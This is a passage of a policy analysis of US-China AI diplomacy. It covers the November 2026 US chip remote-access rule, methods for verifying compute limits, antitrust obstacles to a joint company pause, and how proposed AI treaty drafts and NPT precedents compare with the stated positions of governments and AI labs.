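Washington tightened those controls in November 2026. Chinese developers could not legally import the best Nvidia chips, so many had rented them in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the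 threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" and explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A frontier training run needs far more than that, so the limit would catch any serious one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

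The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so his department is restricting China's chips while he negotiates with China about safety.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted but still asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat is credible because China has retaliated before. According to CNA, when the United States extended its controls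 to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded the next month with sweeping limits on rare earths, and both governments then shelved their measures.

The rule could hurt Chinese AI companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* estimates that China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. But DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, and Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

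Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to throttle Chinese AI, and to give up that threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

The game helps explain why this might work. If mutual restraint is worth only 1.8 to China, because it would stay behind, and racing is worth 2, China refuses. If chip controls reduce the value of racing to 1, restraint becomes the better choice, provided that inspectors catch cheating about three times in four. But China would have to believe that the controls would ease once it agreed. Controls that stayed in place regardless would also reduce the value of the agreement, leaving China little reason to sign.

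Amodei's plan to keep the controls while coordinating on safety may preserve the American lead, but it gives up most of the controls' value in negotiations.

Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt that the controls are about safety. Neither the Biden administration nor Trump has offered to lift them in return for limits on frontier AI. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalls telling a counterpart that the Cold War superpowers had been slow to learn to cooperate on nuclear dangers. The counterpart answered that the process had turned out badly for the Soviets. A government that suspects its rival of wanting it to collapse will suspect that a safety agreement serves the same aim.

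Some in the United States also distrust China. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges that Beijing is not very willing to make or keep robust commitments on AI safety. If so, easing the controls early would give up the US lead in exchange for a promise that Beijing might not keep.

Washington has not used its leverage consistently. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment criticised Trump's decision to allow some advanced chip sales to China, apparently for nothing in return. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of licence denial to case-by-case review. The November rule followed ten months later. Chinese negotiators can reasonably wonder whether a concession would survive the next change in US policy.

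Nvidia has long argued for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* replies that China already depends on American chips and is building its own industry anyway. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China began building that industry long before the US export controls. But the controls probably speed up the work, and The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* warns that a shift to domestic chips may be hard to reverse. The leverage that chips give the United States is therefore likely to be greater in 2027 than in 2032. A large Chinese chip industry would also make inspection harder, because American and Taiwanese sales records would no longer show roughly how many advanced chips China had.

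### What could inspectors check?

When governments say that nobody could verify an AI agreement, they are right about some agreements and probably wrong about others. The location of large numbers of chips is easiest to check, what those chips are used for is harder, and research in places the inspectors don't know about is hardest.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares on-site inspection, which is established but invasive, with less intrusive methods such as video inspections and a new location check that uses timed signals. The paper suggests that governments could try these methods on export controls before they need them for a treaty. American licensing could therefore produce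 some of the tools for an agreement even while it makes negotiations harder.

Several methods could help to distinguish training from ordinary use:

- An inspector could meter a building's electricity. Large training runs repeat the same steps over and over, which leaves a rhythm in the power supply. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter outside the chips detected most training runs disguised as ordinary use within a day, and hiding one took a great deal of extra computing power.
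- The owner could agree to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to everything else. Such a group can answer customers' questions but cannot easily join a huge training run. The limits might also obstruct legitimate work with images and video.
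- The inspector could record a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. If the developer later shows that its declared work matches the fingerprints, the inspector can conclude that the cluster was not doing anything else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes this for parties that do not trust each other's processors.

All three work only in buildings that the inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out progress in secret data centres. A sensible cheat would train there, so p in the game depends mostly on the chance of finding the hidden site rather than on the quality of the electricity meter.

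A very large site would be hard to hide because it needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find such sites. The paper also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which would be easier to conceal.

Rules on research itself would be the hardest to enforce. Inspectors could check a developer's training data for forbidden material, such as too much AI-generated text, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that forbidden improvements would be hard to define.

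Nobody has measured p, the chance of catching a violation, for a real agreement between hostile states, so any figure is a guess. Catching half of the attempts to hide a very large training run looks achievable if both countries admit inspectors and watch each other by satellite. Catching four in five might be too, but that is a much bolder claim. For secret algorithmic research, even half seems optimistic. The difficulty of verification is therefore a good reason to start with limits on large training runs, but it doesn't justify refusing every limit.

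### Sovereignty, speed and capture

American officials say global governance would sacrifice self-determination. The best version of this argument is that voters can remove legislators who pass a foolish AI law, but not an inspectorate in Vienna or a majority of foreign governments. Inspectors might also learn secrets that matter to the country's defence.

The United States has dealt with this problem before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and admits international inspectors to private chemical plants. Its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that samples stay in the country for analysis. An AI treaty could have similar protections, but China would want them too, and if either government could refuse any inspection it found awkward, p would fall. Governments would have to decide how much sovereignty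 to give up for verification.

International bodies can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about twelve years to negotiate and over four more to enter into force. An AI threshold agreed that slowly would be useless by the time it took effect.

But some treaties take effect and can be updated more quickly. In September 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer, and it was in force by January 1989. Its parties can vote to tighten the cuts on controlled gases without ratifying a new treaty, and they have done so repeatedly. An AI treaty could use the same method to update its thresholds. The United States would then have to accept that other countries might outvote it on a technical limit, which raises the argument about sovereignty again.

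The worry about capture is partly about China. Washington has reason to fear rules written in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote and the United States lost the vote on the AI panel by a wide margin. It could avoid this problem by dealing with Beijing directly. Under a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites without involving a UN agency.

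Keeping AI rules national would not remove the danger of capture, because companies can capture national regulators as well. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Small companies have good reason to fear regulation that large ones ask for. A company with thousands of staff can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot, and a licensing system lets officials keep newcomers out. After the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, many websites dropped smaller technology suppliers, and Google's relative position improved.

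Frontier AI differs in that training a leading model already costs far more than most start-ups can raise, so a rule that applies only above a high threshold adds little to that barrier. The rule becomes a bigger obstacle if legislators leave the threshold fixed while computing gets cheaper, because it then covers companies it was never meant for.

The effect also depends on what the rule requires. Licences tend to help incumbents, but a ceiling on capability hurts them most, because they have to stop while everyone below it catches up.

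Countries face the same choice between a common ceiling and proportional cuts. If the United States and China accepted a common ceiling, China could close the gap, and American supporters of the race would object. Cutting each country's computing power by the same proportion would keep China behind, a position that Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse. Beijing has reason to fear that kind of entrenchment, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave privileged status only to states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Negotiators might find a compromise, such as a common ceiling that China may approach only gradually, with access to more chips if inspectors find that it is complying.

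### Can the companies slow down together?

If governments will not agree, the developers could try to agree among themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement to limit output much like price-fixing. If five companies promised each other not to train a better model before next summer, they would be limiting what customers could buy.

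Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to hold back a technology. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers' motives were worse than those of an AI company worried about losing control of its models, but they too had agreed to hold back a technology.

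Antitrust law probably allows developers to share information about security flaws and agree on methods for testing models. Each developer can decide on its own to slow down, and they can lobby together for a law that would slow them all. A joint pause is legally doubtful. Even if the Justice Department said it did not plan to sue, a customer or a smaller competitor could still sue for triple damages.

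Congress has exempted farm cooperatives and insurers from parts of antitrust law, and it could pass the limited exemption that Amodei wants. But companies allowed to discuss the pace of research might also discuss prices or keep out a competitor, so officials would probably need to attend the meetings and approve the results.

A binding limit avoids most of the antitrust problem. If a statute forbids training above a certain level, each developer can comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to prefer legislation to a private pact, such as the agreement among laboratories that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November.

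## How far are these positions from what treaty drafts would require?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a draft treaty that would limit frontier AI, so the best texts for comparison come from researchers. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They wrote it because they think superhuman AI built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe, a view that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats.

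Miotti drafted a shorter treaty two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed proposals of this kind in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and recommended a milder one.

### What would the drafts require?

| Duty | MIRI draft | Miotti's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval needed above 10^22 (Article IV); limits on research (Article VIII) | Ban above 10^24, regulation above 10^21 (Article II) |
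| Registration of chips and data centres | Register of all clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent (Article V); tracking of new chips (Article VI) | States report where large concentrations of hardware are (Article V) |
| Inspection | Continuous checks at registered sites (Article VII); inspections of suspected sites (Article X) | Talks on admitting independent evaluators (Article V) and creating an agency (Article VI) |
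| Incident notification | States report any illegal training run they discover (Article IV) | Hotline between leaders; states and developers report dangers (Article VIII) |
| Human control of weapons | None | None, though the ban covers military AI (Article II) |
| Sharing of benefits | Members may buy and use chips (Articles VI and VII) | Good-faith cooperation on sharing benefits (Article VII) |
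| Penalties | Loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, force (Articles XI and XII) | States report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council (Article II) |

Both drafts would forbid training above 10^24 operations, but today's frontier models take roughly 10^27, a thousand times as much. The European Union's extra duties for the most capable models begin at 10^25, ten times the level at which the drafts would ban training. Scholefield and colleagues also found that the international proposals they reviewed mostly set lower thresholds than American and European legislators had chosen.

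The MIRI team wanted a margin of safety because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same computing power every year. It would have preferred to limit what models can do, but thinks nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

If a Chinese university wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations, Article IV of the MIRI draft would require China to first show the treaty's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both need to approve the training in writing, and the university could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could still order a pause if the model developed worrying abilities.

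People could keep using models that existed before the treaty took effect, but nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to retrain one. Miotti would ban possessing or using models above his limit as well as developing them, so his Article II, read literally, would make today's ChatGPT illegal.

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, states would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary and register it. They would update the register every 90 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The team estimates they would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so cheating with a smaller, unregistered cluster would be very slow.

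Finding clusters this small would be difficult, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s and might miss smaller ones. The MIRI team itself expects searching to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would be easier to accept. It would require audits of the models, security and management of developers above a computing threshold, and it would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty resembles the American law that Dario Amodei wants, except that several countries would run it.

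Its main weakness is the tests. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so someone has to bear the burden of proof. Officials may rarely be able to stop a model if they must prove it dangerous, while developers may rarely be able to continue if they must prove it safe. Sam Altman put the burden on developers in his September remarks to the Security Council.

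### Where do the five actors stand?

The next table compares these duties with what the two governments and three of the companies have accepted. "Bound by law" means a law already imposes a duty of this kind, even if that law applies only in some places. "Accepted in words" covers statements that nobody can enforce. "Proposed on conditions" means the actor supports the duty if others accept it too or meet certain standards. Each date marks the latest statement found or, for a law, the start of enforcement. Asterisks mark disputed classifications.

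| Duty | United States | China | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training or capability | Refused (Nov 2026)* | No statement found* | Proposed on conditions (Nov 2026) | Proposed on conditions (Nov 2026) | Proposed on conditions (Jan 2026) |
| Registration of chips and data centres | No statement found | No statement found | Accepted in words (May 2023) | No statement found | No statement found |
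| Inspection | Refused (Nov 2026) | No statement found | Bound by law (Aug 2026)* | Bound by law (Aug 2026)* | Bound by law (Aug 2026)* |
| Incident notification | Accepted in words (Nov 2026) | Accepted in words (Sept 2026) | Bound by law (Aug 2026) | Bound by law (Aug 2026) | Bound by law (Aug 2026) |
| Human control of weapons | Accepted in words (Nov 2026) | Accepted in words (Nov 2024) | Accepted in words (Feb 2026) | Accepted in words (Feb 2026) | Accepted in words (Feb 2025) |
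| Sharing of benefits | Accepted in words (Feb 2026) | Accepted in words (Nov 2026) | Proposed on conditions (July 2026) | Proposed on conditions (June 2026) | Accepted in words (2025) |
| Penalties | No statement found | No statement found | Bound by law (Aug 2026) | Bound by law (Aug 2026) | Bound by law (Aug 2026) |

Whether the United States refuses limits is disputable. Donald Trump spoke against controlling AI on 19 November, but by the 20th he was promising "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping. If those guardrails included a limit on training, the right label for the American position would be "accepted in words". Trump has not said what they are, so his explicit refusal seems the better guide for now. He also objects to "globalist regulation", which plainly rules out a global inspectorate, though perhaps not an exchange of inspectors with China alone.

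The treaty drafts restrict computing power, chips and research. Xi's insistence on "human control" could be counted as China accepting a limit in words, but it doesn't limit any of these.

The EU's AI Act requires the companies to accept inspection of the models they offer in Europe. The MIRI team's draft would require inspectors in the data centre before training starts, wherever the data centre is. A reader who counts only that kind of access as inspection would mark OpenAI and Anthropic "accepted in words", because both have promised to admit outside evaluators.

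The companies' positions on weapons are also weaker than a treaty duty. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI said its Pentagon agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons, but kept a general commitment to "appropriate human oversight".

OpenAI and Anthropic have called for limits, as Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported, but these are much looser than the limits in the treaty drafts. Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades.

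Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", a position incompatible with the MIRI draft. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and its new shareholders presumably expect it to train larger models.

### What did the nuclear powers accept?

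The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of its leading states than the MIRI draft would. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts with no article on disarmament. Other countries pressed for one, and the superpowers eventually accepted Article VI, a duty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also conclude these nuclear disarmament negotiations. But when the Marshall Islands sued over this duty, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether any state had broken it.

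The nuclear-weapon states also avoided compulsory inspection. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not American ones, so in December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA. All five nuclear-weapon states later made "voluntary offer" agreements, and China's took effect in 1989. Each state lists the facilities that inspectors may visit and leaves out those it uses for defence. The agency selects only a few of the listed facilities for inspection, partly to save money for inspections that might uncover a new weapons programme.

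A voluntary offer for AI could work in a similar way, though neither the United States nor China has made one. Each might list a few data centres and let the other's inspectors in. The inspectors would learn nothing about unlisted sites, so a government could train its most dangerous model at one of those. But the inspectors could test their methods in real data centres, and each government could find out how well it could protect its companies' secrets.

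The argument for the NPT's light duties is that heavier ones would probably have kept the superpowers out, and without the superpowers the treaty could hardly have restrained anyone else. The treaty also left room for later agreements. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, though most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War, and the treaty's disarmament clause, Article VI, may have had little to do with them.

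Countries that accepted heavier duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or refused to, have good grounds to object to this inequality. India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, largely out of frustration with slow progress on disarmament under Article VI of the earlier treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban.

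The case for light duties is also weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT could slow the spread of nuclear weapons while five states kept theirs, but the drafts address a danger that comes mainly from the leading states' own developers. Miotti's Article IX, on ending an AI arms race, closely follows Article VI of the NPT, but he combined it with a ban on training. If negotiators dropped the ban and kept Article IX, both governments might sign the treaty without having to stop anything.

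The MIRI team chose almost the opposite arrangement. The United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else, but they would run the system as the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, without a vote by the other countries. (Under *Article III* of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Council could settle some disagreements by majority vote after 24 hours.) Smaller countries might resent this as much as they resent the NPT.

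The veto also weakens inspection. If the United States suspected China of hiding a data centre, it would need the Council's consent to send inspectors there, and China could veto the request. Yet Article XII would let the United States act alone on "credible evidence" by sabotaging the site or, as a last resort, bombing it. China would have promised not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. The team argues that states would defend themselves anyway and that clear rules would deter cheating. Even so, neither government seems likely to accept this article.

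Withdrawal would also be harder than under the NPT, which a state can leave on three months' notice. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and that the United States would give up its lead under it.

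### Which duties are within reach?

Washington and Beijing have come closest to accepting incident notification and human control of weapons, through the promised channel and their statements on military AI. Both also offer other countries help with AI, but they choose who gets it and on what terms. China's founding treaty for the World AI Cooperation Organization may eventually make some cooperation a legal duty.

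Other researchers have suggested making benefits part of a larger exchange. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for a "Grand Bargain", in which the United States and China would start negotiations at once and set up an international AI agency by 2028. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the NPT, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The MIRI draft offers its members little beyond continued access to chips, and Beijing would probably ask for more.

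Neither the United States nor China has offered to cap training, register its own chips, admit inspectors to its laboratories or accept penalties. The leaders of more than 20 countries asked for binding safety measures in September, but few of those countries have a frontier developer that the measures would bind. Researchers largely agree on registration and inspection. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations.

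Limits on research have even less support. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, because progress in either would let developers do more with less hardware. None of the five actors in the table appears to have accepted anything like it.

Registration may be the easiest of these duties to start. The American chip rule of November already requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies abroad. The MIRI register would have a much lower threshold and include American owners, but officials would need some of the same information about who controls the chips.

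Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to their treaty in five stages. The second stage includes secure channels between American and Chinese officials, advance notice of major training runs, and confidential yearly reports on the most powerful systems. The third introduces limits on training.

Advance notice of training runs has a useful precedent. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, which reduced the danger of a mistake without limiting either side's missiles. Notice of training runs would likewise leave the United States and China free to train. But each government would first have to know what its own companies were planning, and Trump revoked the executive order that required American developers to report this.
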